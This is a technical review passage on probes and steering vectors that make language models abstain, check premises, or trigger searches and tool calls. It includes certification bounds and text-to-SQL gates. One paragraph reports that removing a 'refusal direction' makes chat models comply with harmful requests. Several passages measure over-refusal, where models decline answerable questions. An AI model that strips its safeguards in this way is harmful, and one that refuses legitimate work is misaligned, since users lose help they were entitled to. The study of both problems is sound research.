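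The wrong-answer budget has its own bound. Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Each model has only 18 to 23 wrong answers for certification, which is too few to certify a strict budget. Even a gate that showed none of 18 wrong answers would have a bound of 0.15, and Wagner's policy met no wrong-answer budget below 50% on any model.

The bound assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the certification questions. *Risk-certified prompt optimization* states this assumption separately for each class, and it helps to do the same here. The bound still holds if the share of unanswerable questions doubles but they are of the same kinds, because the gate will answer the same fraction of them. It may not hold if people start to ask other kinds of unanswerable question. For example, a certificate from SelfAware doesn't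 cover the false premises in CREPE, where a probe trained on SelfAware is much less accurate.

The operator must also fix the policy and the budgets in advance, because leaving out whatever failed can improve any certificate. In a separate experiment on Gemma, Wagner built a gate that used sparse autoencoder features to classify statements about capitals, official languages and currencies as true, false or unknown to the model. Of the 51 groups of matched statements about capitals and languages that the gate answered, one contained errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate per group at 7.4% with 90% confidence. But Wagner had dropped currencies after seeing in the same data that the model judged them unreliably, and so doesn't present the figure as a main result.

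### How many right answers get through

Each model answered only 8 to 17 test questions correctly, so counts are more informative than percentages. An asterisk marks policies that met both budgets on the certification questions.

| Right answers let through | Gemma 2 2B (of 8) | Qwen2.5 3B (of 8) | Qwen2.5 7B (of 11) | Llama 3.1 8B (of 16) | Qwen2.5 14B (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 1* | 3 | 3* | 5* | 7 |
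| Answerability alone | 4 | 1 | 6* | 7* | 6* |
| Two thresholds | 5 | 6 | 11 | 12* | 8* |
| Learned combination | 7* | 6 | 8 | 13* | 8 |

Llama is the only model on which all four policies met the budgets. The two-threshold policy let through 12 of its 16 correct answers, a correct-answer coverage of 0.75. The policy that used confidence alone let through 5, or 0.31. The learned combination, a logistic regression that merges both signals into one score with one threshold, let through 13, or 0.81.

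Sixteen answers are too few to separate methods with similar results. The exact 95% confidence interval is 48% to 93% for 12 out of 16, and 11% to 59% for 5 out of 16. The difference between using two thresholds and using confidence alone is large enough to take seriously, but the learned combination's lead of one answer is not evidence that it works better.

The two-threshold policy met both budgets on two models, fewer than confidence alone or answerability alone, which each met them on three. On Qwen2.5 7B it let through every right answer but also 9 of 22 wrong ones, which put the bound at 0.60. The policy probably did worse because two adjustable thresholds make it easier to find a pair that only just meets the budgets on the tuning questions and then fails on new ones. The published counts show that answerability alone also earned a certificate at 14B, although Wagner describes the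 two-threshold policy as the only one that did.

Wagner argues for two thresholds over the learned combination because an operator may need to report the two risks separately. That argument is weak, since the experiment also computes both bounds for the learned combination. A better reason is that with two thresholds the operator can see which score failed, and so whether to reply "Your question seems to rest on a mistake" or "I don't know". A merged score gives no basis for choosing between these replies.

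Wagner also attributes the failures on the smaller models to their low accuracy. But the budget limits a share of the wrong answers, and that share needn't rise because there are more of them. Accuracy matters for a different promise, that few of the answers shown will be wrong. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives the least abstention such a promise requires. If a model would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and at most a share α of the shown answers may be wrong, any gate must abstain on at least

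(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions. The argument is short. Suppose the gate answers a share p of the questions. It shows at most αp errors, and at best everything it withholds is an error, which accounts for another 1 − p. So μ can't exceed αp + 1 − p, and rearranging gives the formula. In Wagner's sample, half the questions have no answer and Llama got 58% of the rest wrong, so μ is 0.79 if every answer to an unanswerable question counts as an error. Keeping errors to 10% of the answers shown would mean abstaining on at least 77% of the questions, however good the probe.

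To test how much the results depended on the split, Wagner repeated the procedure 100 times on each of four models, with a new random split each time. The two-threshold policy was certified in 68 of the 100 runs on Llama, but in only 18 on Gemma, 22 on Qwen2.5 7B and 32 on Qwen2.5 3B. Its average coverage on Llama was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the split that gave 0.75 was fairly lucky. The audit gives no such averages for the other policies, so the evidence for its advantage over confidence alone comes from one split.

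No certified gate exceeded the budget for unanswerable questions on the test questions. The worst result for wrong answers was on Gemma, where one of 18 certified gates exceeded the budget. This is better than the theory requires. A 95% bound limits bad certificates to 5% of all attempts, so if only 18 of 100 attempts produce a certificate, five of those 18 could be bad without breaking the bound. However, all 100 runs reshuffle the same questions, so the audit can't show what happens when the questions change.

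On CREPE, gating blocks a much larger share of the sound questions. Forum answers are long and hard to mark as right or wrong, so Wagner used only an answerability threshold there, allowed at most 15% of the questions with false premises to be answered, and trained the probe on a separate set of questions. Four of the five models could be certified to meet that limit. With the gate in place, those four answered 7% to 9% of the test questions with false premises, but only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

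Llama had the best of these results, answering 25% of sound questions and 7.7% of those with a false premise. In a stream of 1,000 questions with CREPE's natural mix, the gate would answer about 188 of the 750 sound questions and 19 of the other 250. The share of answers that accept a false premise would fall from 25% to 9%, but four out of five users would get no answer. On Qwen2.5 3B, the gate answered 9% of both kinds of question, so it did no better than answering at random at the same rate. That split was unlucky, since the model's coverage of sound questions averaged 18% in the audit. The certificate was still valid because it limits failures and doesn't require the gate to be useful. With a signal this weak, an operator may do better using the probe to trigger a check of the premise than to block the question.

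### Gating questions to a database

Unanswerable questions can do more damage when the model writes code. Many companies let staff search a database by typing questions in plain language, which a model translates into SQL, the standard database language. If a question can't be answered from the data, the query may still run and return a plausible table.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 16 recent models notice such a problem. It paired each of 1,800 valid questions with a flawed version, for example one that asks about a "person with id 5" in a database where it is unclear who counts as a person. With ordinary instructions, the models recognised 32% of the flaws on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognised 49%.

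Warnings in the prompt helped the models recognise flawed questions, but they then wrote SQL for fewer valid ones. When the prompt mentioned that the question might contain errors, the models recognised 67% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 90% of the valid questions. Stating that the question was flawed raised recognition to 93% but reduced the share of valid questions for which they wrote SQL to 52%, and to 0.4% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. A firm warning therefore mostly makes models more likely to treat any question as flawed, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote SQL for 94% of valid questions. Even with the milder warning, the models recognised fewer than a quarter of the ambiguous questions.

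A gate on hidden states can make this decision before the model writes any SQL. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their main difficulty was the schema, the description of the database's tables and columns in the prompt. Schemas are long, but the evidence that a question can't be answered may lie in a few tokens, such as the name of a column that doesn't exist. If a mismatch between question and schema affects the hidden states of 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, a probe that averages over all tokens dilutes the effect a hundredfold and mixes it with other differences between schemas.

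Ren and colleagues therefore replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of four layers and 19 million parameters, under 0.3% of the size of the language model. It takes the hidden states of all tokens from one middle layer and shrinks each from 4,096 numbers to 512. In every layer of the network, an attention step lets tokens exchange information, so that a word in the question can be compared with the column names. An ordinary processing step follows, and then a gated one:

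SwiGLU(**x**) = W_d (SiLU(W_g **x**) ⊙ (W_u **x**)), where SiLU(z) = z · σ(z).

The matrices W_u and W_g each turn the token's vector **x** into a new list of numbers. SiLU pushes strongly negative entries of the W_g list close to zero, and the network then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙). If an entry from W_u is 2 and the matching entry from W_g is −4, the product is about −0.14, which nearly removes the feature. If the W_g entry is 3 instead, the product is about 5.7. Training can teach the network to suppress features of routine schema text and amplify signs of a mismatch. W_d converts the result back to 512 numbers, which the network adds to the token's vector. After four such layers, the network averages over tokens and computes a probability that the question is answerable. If that probability is below a threshold, the system abstains.

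Averaged over four datasets, the gate's F1 score was 88.5% on Llama and 88.8% on Qwen. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that are flagged). Flagging every case in a balanced test set would score about 67%. The gate scored highest, about 99%, on an internal set of Chinese business questions and lowest, about 80%, on AMBROSIA, a set of ambiguous database questions. One of the four datasets, SQuAD 2.0, contains questions about text passages, not databases.

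On TriageSQL, a set of database questions, the full network scored 87.1% with Qwen and a linear probe scored 70.4%. Replacing the gated step with an ordinary one gave 83.0%, and removing it gave 85.4%, so gating accounts for only a small part of the gain. An older type of probe, a small neural network that reads only the last token, scored 82.6%. This suggests that much of the schema problem comes from averaging over tokens too early, and that a probe can avoid it by reading the state at the end of the prompt. Across all four datasets, the older probe trailed the full network by about 4 points on Qwen and 6 on Llama. Each dataset had 300 test questions.

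It is harder to tell how many answerable questions the gate blocks. For TriageSQL, Ren and colleagues report 85.0% accuracy, 77.2% precision and 99.8% recall, but they don't state which class counts as positive. These figures imply that the test set is split about evenly between the two classes and that nearly all the errors are false positives. If "unanswerable" is the positive class, the gate blocks almost every unanswerable question but also about 30% of the answerable ones. If "answerable" is the positive class, it blocks almost no answerable questions but lets through about 30% of the unanswerable ones.

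Speed is a clearer advantage. The probe adds about 2 milliseconds to the model's single pass over the prompt, for a total of 54 milliseconds. Semantic entropy needs ten sampled answers, and the paper gives its time as 520 milliseconds in one place and 740 in another. The gate needs training for each new domain, which takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor. Its mistakes typically involve columns with similar meanings, such as revenue and gross profit, and questions that require combining several tables.

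A gate can also act later, while the model is listing the tables and columns it needs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model they had fine-tuned for that step. Its token probabilities were close to 1 whether or not it chose the right tables, so they couldn't be used to detect errors. The researchers instead trained a small classifier on each layer's hidden states to detect the token where the list first goes wrong. They combined the classifiers from the five best layers and stopped the model whenever the combined prediction flagged a token.

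On BIRD, a demanding set of database questions, the model alone picked exactly the right tables 79.7% of the time. With the gate, it completed the list for 68% of questions and was right on 98.9% of those. The gate needlessly stopped it on 12.8% of all questions, about one in six of those it would have got right. Chen and colleagues assume, as Wagner does, that new questions resemble the training questions.

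Certificates for database questions have a further weakness, which is that the labels marking answers as correct can be wrong. These labels usually come from running the model's query and a reference query on one database and comparing the results. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table by coincidence, for example if every employee over 60 works in the same office. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, used such labels to calibrate an abstention rule that would limit wrong answers to 10% of questions. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the true rates of wrong answers were 20.0% and 17.2%. The rule used agreement among 50 sampled queries instead of hidden states, but the same labeling errors would affect a probe.

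Comparing the queries on several databases per schema is a stricter test, but it didn't solve the problem. According to the experts, only about 37% of the answers it rejected were wrong, and 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted were also wrong.

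## Using a probe to trigger a check, a search or a question

When a score falls below its threshold, a gate can send the question to a different prompt, a search engine or a calculator, or ask the user for whatever is missing, instead of printing "I don't know". False alarms then do less harm. A needless search takes some time and money, but the user still gets an answer, unlike when Wagner's gate blocked a sound question from CREPE.

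The best response depends on which score is low. A search could find the papers that Andrej Karpathy wrote, but the system has to ask a stranger how much their dog weighs.

### Checking the premise

If a question may rest on a false premise, the system can prompt the model to check the premise. Wagner tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. The answerability probe had not been trained on any of these questions. Wagner set the hypotheses and failure criteria before running the test.

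One prompt asked for an answer, and the other told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. A reply counted as a challenge only if it explicitly denied the premise. With the plain prompt, the model challenged no false premises. With the checking prompt, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the questions with no false premise. In some of those cases it invented a mistake ("Neosporin is not an antibiotic").

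Wagner then used the probe to choose the prompt. The 35% of questions with the lowest answerability scores got the checking prompt, and the rest got the plain one. For comparison, Wagner also gave the checking prompt to a random 35% of questions. Wagner repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Questions challenged | Llama: false premise | Llama: sound | Qwen: false premise | Qwen: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
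| Checking prompt for all | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Checking prompt for a random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| Checking prompt for 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

If there are equal numbers of questions with and without a false premise, the probe raises the precision of the challenges (the share that hit a false premise) on Llama from 74/(74 + 57), or about 56%, to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%. On Qwen, precision rises from 49% to 72%. Wagner writes that the probe roughly triples precision, but these increases are much smaller. On Llama, the ratio of deserved to undeserved challenges more than doubles, from 1.3 to 3.

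The probe helps, but false premises are rarer in practice than in this test. In 1,000 questions with CREPE's natural mix, Llama with the probe would challenge 105 of the 250 false premises and 105 of the 750 sound questions, so half of its challenges would be mistaken. If every question got the checking prompt instead, about 70% of the challenges would be mistaken.

The probe can help decide when to check for a mistake, but the model still has to identify the right one. Wagner used another model to compare the replies to the checking prompt with CREPE's reference corrections. This second model confirmed a correct challenge on 47% of the false-premise questions for Llama and 61% for Qwen. It confirmed 53% of Llama's explicit challenges. If that share also holds for the questions the probe selects, only about 22% of false premises would get an explicit and correct challenge. The true figure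 may be higher, since the comparison can miss a correction that paraphrases the reference, but some of the unconfirmed corrections were confidently wrong.

### Deciding when to search

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Searching every time is slow, and irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. So researchers have tried using the model's hidden states to decide when to search.

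An early example is *Probing-RAG*, by Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024). Their system had Gemma 2B write out its reasoning and a draft answer. Small neural networks at several layers then used the average hidden state over the draft to predict whether the answer was right. If the prediction was unfavourable, the system searched, had the model write a new draft using the documents it found, and checked again.

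The system averaged 35.8% accuracy over five question sets, compared with 29.2% without searching and 27.4% with one search per question. It didn't search at all on 57% of questions. With this system, Gemma still correctly answered 91% to 97% of the questions it could answer unaided, compared with only 70% to 85% when every question triggered a search. With a larger model, Mistral 7B, the advantage over searching every time was much smaller (34.7% against 32.4%).

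*SeaKR*, by Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024), measures disagreement among hidden states instead of training a probe. Llama 2 7B generates 20 continuations of the same prompt, and the system takes the hidden state at the end of each. It arranges the inner products of these vectors in a table, called a Gram matrix, and computes a score from the table's determinant. For two vectors of length 1 with inner product c, the determinant is

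1 · 1 − c · c = 1 − c².

This is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. A high score means the continuations differ, and it triggers a search. The system then tries three of the retrieved passages and keeps the one that lowers the score most.

SeaKR beat earlier methods on questions that require combining several facts, but the trigger contributed little. When Yao and colleagues made the system search at every step, its F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell by 0.3 to 2.1 points on three question sets. F1 fell by 1.1 to 2.8 points when they used the search engine's top passage instead of choosing a passage by the model's uncertainty score.

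*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 ways of deciding when to search, all with Llama 3.1 8B. The table includes SeaKR and a much simpler rule based on the highest entropy that the model's token probabilities reach in its answer. Natural Questions contains mostly simple factual questions, while HotpotQA questions require combining facts. Calls and searches are averages per question.

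| | Natural Questions: accuracy | Model calls | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 28.6% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 41.0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Token entropy | 50.6% | 1.7 | 0.73 | 41.4% | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 42.4% | 9.9 | 1.76 |

SeaKR allows at most one search on simple questions, so an average of 1.00 means that it searched almost every time. This may be because its threshold came from experiments on Llama 2. It did worse than always searching, which must be due to other parts of the system, such as its prompts. Yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SeaKR's score was good at identifying which simple questions the model could answer alone.

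The case for selective searching is clearest on TriviaQA. With the token-entropy rule, the model searched on about 22% of questions and answered 65.0% of all questions correctly, compared with 63.6% when it never searched and 61.0% when it always searched.

Some uncertain questions may need more reasoning instead of more documents. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, give the example of who coaches Chelsea. The training text may name several past coaches, so the model may need to work out which is the latest. The coach of a small club such as Forest Green Rovers may hardly appear in the training text, so the system has to search. Dey and colleagues propose one probe to estimate how often a fact appeared in training and another to estimate how much different versions of it compete. Their preliminary results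 test entropy scores instead of these probes. Using the scores to decide when to search worked better than either never searching or always searching on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B.

*Deep Research*, a 2025 survey, describes a shift in search systems from triggers of this kind to models trained with reinforcement learning to decide when to search.

### Deciding when to call a tool

The same approach can determine whether a model should use a calculator, a program or another tool. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MeCo that first asks the model whether it needs a tool. The model answers "yes" or "no" with a short explanation, and a probe scores the hidden state at the first word. A correct "yes" tends to score higher than a mistaken one, and a correct "no" tends to score lower than a mistaken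 one, so MeCo sets a separate threshold for each answer and uses these thresholds to correct the model's decision.

On a set of 1,040 requests, MeCo raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct decisions from 58.3% to 74.0%. With a longer prompt that explained when tools help and gave examples, the share rose only from 61.9% to 65.0%. On decisions about whether to search, MeCo reached 76%, but a threshold on the probability of "yes" reached 75% without using hidden states. Li and colleagues didn't test whether better decisions led to better final answers.

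They also gave every model the same labels, although a strong model may not need a calculator for a sum that a weak one gets wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, labelled the need for a tool separately for each of four small models. Each model tried each question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted the tool as necessary if the model failed even once. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

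The models called a tool they didn't need, or failed to call one they did need, on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of TruthfulQA questions. Qwen3 8B used the calculator needlessly on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B failed to use it when it was needed on 39%. Probes could detect the need fairly well on arithmetic, but less well on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to the step from this internal signal to the call. In late layers at the last token of the prompt, the direction that predicts need was nearly perpendicular to the one that predicts a call.

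A system can act on a probe's score by writing the start of the model's reply. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the hidden states from all layers at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. Depending on the score, the system begins the reply with a sentence saying either that the model can solve the problem directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there. They tested six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on tasks that ranged from trivial to impossible without a tool.

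On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. Among alternatives that used prompts or had the model first reason about whether it needed a tool, the best one with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%. Telling a model that tools were expensive also made it skip calls it needed. With Qwen3 4B, reducing the average by one call per task lowered accuracy by 42 points on hard tasks and 17 on easy ones. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned first, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described tool calls without making them.

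The probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96, but the wording of the tasks may explain part of that. Easy tasks include small sums and famous facts, while hard ones include arithmetic with trillions and questions about invented people. Within a single level of difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96, although each level mixes many kinds of task. In a more realistic test with Search-o1, a system that searches the web while it reasons, Sun and colleagues cut search calls by up to 56% with no loss of accuracy.

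A gate could also act after the model has written a tool call but before the system runs it. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, from the last token of the call, whether the call is wrong. Such a gate would be most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

### Asking the user

An answerability probe could trigger the model to ask for a missing detail, such as the dog's weight, but there seems to be little evidence on how well this works with real users.

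The closest work is *What Am I Missing?* (2026), in which a probe determines whether a model asks a question partway through its reasoning. The probe compares the hidden state before and after the model drafts a question, and predicts how likely the model is to reach the right answer once it has a reply. The replies come from a teacher model, so the setup doesn't measure how much unnecessary questions would annoy a human user.

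Other recent systems do ask the user questions, but they decide whether to ask based on text. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent write a score for how much the request leaves unspecified. A score of 0 means the request specifies every detail, and 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate model reads the conversation and returns either "NO" or one short question.

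A probe might take less compute than either, and hidden states revealed false premises better than Wagner's direct questions to the model. But an answerability score doesn't show what is missing. As with false premises, the model would have to work that out itself, and a badly chosen question would waste the user's time even when the probe was correctly triggered.

### Gating single claims in a long answer

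Long answers usually mix right and wrong claims, so a single score for the whole answer has limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text.

To label the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. An entity counted as fabricated if the evidence didn't support it or wasn't sufficient. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

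The basic probe is a logistic regression on each token's hidden state, near the end of the network. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. If the tokens in "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the entity gets 0.9. This matters in training too, because "born in" may be fine even if the year is wrong. The training loss is therefore

L = (1 − ω) · L_token + ω · L_entity,

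where L_token penalises errors on every token and L_entity looks only at the highest-scoring token in each entity. Training starts with ω = 0, so that the probe learns from every token, and gradually raises it to 1, so that the probe can concentrate on the most telling one.

A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the language model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the original. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B are:

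| | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The results on the medical questions are encouraging because those questions were not in the training data. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. A later paper, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), reports better detection with small neural networks than with linear probes.

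On the long factual answers, the LoRA probe caught 72% of fabricated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 50 entities, 10 of them fabricated, it would flag about 7 of the fabricated entities and 4 of the 40 supported ones. That would be useful for highlighting claims for a reader to check, but about 3 fabrications would go unmarked. The labels contain errors, so the true rates could differ somewhat. Focusing on entities also makes it harder to catch a false link between two real ones, such as the claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris.

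The probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. An operator who can't access a closed model's hidden states could therefore run its answers through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states. This requires an extra pass, and Obeso and colleagues tested cross-model detection only among five open models. Detection was harder when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the knowledge needed to detect the larger one's mistakes.

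Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know". They tested this on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Without the intervention, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

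The same rule would work far worse on long answers. If each genuine entity has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, an answer with 40 genuine entities and no fabricated ones would be kept only 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). It would be better to remove the flagged claim or run a search on it, and keep the rest of the answer. Obeso and colleagues didn't test either option.

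## Steering every answer toward "I don't know"

The simplest way to steer a model toward "I don't know" is to add the same vector to its hidden states on every question, whether or not the model can answer it.

The method comes from research on how models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes a direction computed as the difference between a model's mean hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the hidden states made chat models refuse harmless instructions. Removing it at every layer and token made them comply with many harmful requests they would normally refuse.

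### Deriving the vector

Lavi, Milo and Geva applied this idea to unanswerable questions in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They gave the model a passage with each question and instructed it to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They took 1,200 training questions and 800 validation questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of four datasets.

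They first ran the model on the training questions and averaged its hidden states. For layer ℓ and token position p, the candidate direction is

**v**(ℓ, p) = (mean of **h**(ℓ, p) over unanswerable questions) − (mean of **h**(ℓ, p) over answerable questions).

Suppose two unanswerable questions give the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two answerable questions give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction is the first average minus the second, or (3, 1). The hidden states come from the positions of the tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply.

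This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position. To choose among them, the researchers added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, let the model continue, and recorded the probability p that the reply would begin with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". A candidate's score is the average over the validation questions of

ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a candidate raises p from 0.1 to 0.5 on a question, the term for that question rises from −2.2 to 0. The method selects the candidate with the highest average. For Llama 3 8B, the selected candidate came from layer 16 of 32 on all four datasets, and for Gemma 3 12B it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48. The score does not penalise abstention on answerable questions, so it favours the candidate that increases abstention most over the one that is most selective.

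The last step scales the winning direction to length 1, written **v̂**, and adds it with strength α:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v̂**.

In the toy example, **v̂** is about (0.95, 0.32), and setting α = 2 moves every hidden state by (1.90, 0.63). A negative α pushes the model toward answering.

### What a constant push changes

Averaged over the four datasets, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones at α = 2, and on 19.4% and 2.0% at α = −2. GPT-4o mini classified the replies as answers or abstentions, and its labels matched a person's on all 50 replies that the researchers checked.

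The vector clearly controls abstention, but a strong positive push (α = 2) doesn't help the model choose which questions to abstain on. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, only 50.4% of its abstentions are on unanswerable ones, about the same as abstaining at random. At α = −2 the figure is 91%, but the model then answers four out of five unanswerable questions.

The arithmetic of steering explains most of this. Because **v̂** has length 1, the push raises every hidden state's score along the direction by exactly α:

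(**h** + α**v̂**) · **v̂** = **h** · **v̂** + α.

If an unanswerable question scores 1.5 and an answerable one 0.5, adding 2 to both scores gives 3.5 and 2.5, so the gap is still 1. Later layers may widen or narrow that gap, but the vector carries no information about the particular question. Adding it works much like changing a threshold. It makes the model more or less willing to answer but does little to help it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The same direction can tell them apart when used as a detector, because a detector compares scores between questions.

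Milder steering could still help a model that abstains on the right questions but too rarely, though it can't do much for one that abstains on the wrong questions. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, ask why models answer questions like "What is cot(−540°)?", where the value is undefined. The models may fail to recognise the problem, or they may recognise it without this leading them to abstain. If the second explanation is right, they need a link between their internal signal of the problem and their reply. A constant vector can't supply that link because it is the same whatever the signal.

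Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* shows how a push changes Qwen3 1.7B's individual answers to short factual questions about science, history, culture and film. Kazei took the direction from a probe that separates the model's refusals from its wrong answers, and added it to the hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the results for groups of 30 questions, with the size of the push as a multiple of the hidden state's average length.

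| Original reply | Push | Opens like a refusal | Final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +0.9 | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Correct | +0.9 | 63% | 57% correct, 30% wrong |
| Correct | −1.2 | 0% | 93% correct, 7% wrong |
| Refusal | −1.2 | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% refusals |

A push toward refusal almost always changed how wrong answers began, usually to a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Most of these replies still gave an answer. Doubling the push didn't raise the share of refusals above 30%.

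Of the 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, the push toward "I don't know" turned four answers into refusals and nine into wrong answers, so it caused more errors than needless refusals. A push in the opposite direction changed almost none of the correct answers but turned most refusals into wrong answers. This indicates that the model could not have answered most of the questions it had refused.

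The experiment provides limited evidence about knowledge because Kazei applied the push after the model's last layer, where it can affect only the choice of the first token. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its hidden states, also produced refusals about a third of the time. A push in an earlier layer could also interfere with the recall of facts. In addition, all of this model's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, so they may be weak evidence of how it handles older, obscure facts.

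Kazei pushed Gemma 2 2B's hidden state at layer 19, well before the end of the network. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, respectively, compared with 3% to 20% for pushes of the same length in random directions. A far larger push reached 87%, but pushes longer than the hidden state can disrupt a model whatever their direction. Llama 3.2 3B already refused nearly every question about recent events that it couldn't answer, which left only 12 wrong answers to test.

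### Steering with a single feature

A steering vector can also come from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a sum of feature directions:

**h** ≈ **b** + a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + …,

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's activity. Adding α**d**₁ to the hidden state is the same as raising the first feature's activity by α.

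Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of steering for missing knowledge in *Do I Know This Entity?*. The earlier finding that chat training seems to reuse a familiarity signal from the base model is based on the same features. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

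For each feature, the researchers computed the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7 for players. They then compared each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature with the highest, so a feature active only on famous films would not be chosen. They chose a feature for unknown entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

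The researchers then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the unknown-entity feature at the end of the name and at the tokens before the reply, the model refused almost every time. Adding the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction cut refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

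The refusal rate near 100% was measured only on questions the model should have refused, so it doesn't show how often the push would make the model refuse questions it should answer. The same push did make it decline a question about a well-known player. The push was also about twice the magnitude of the hidden state. It is best seen as another constant push, though its origin is better understood.

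Ferrando and colleagues found that their steering affects more than the opening words. In later layers, some attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) carry facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. Adding the unknown-entity feature may therefore make facts harder for the model to retrieve, as well as making the model less likely to state them.

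A feature that accompanies refusals doesn't necessarily cause them. In Qwen3 1.7B, Kazei found a feature linked to words like "Sorry" that was active on 97% of refusals, but adding it produced no apologies. Another feature promotes the word "as". Adding it at about half the hidden state's length changed the first token to one that opens a refusal on all 30 wrong answers tested, but only about a third of the replies ended as refusals.

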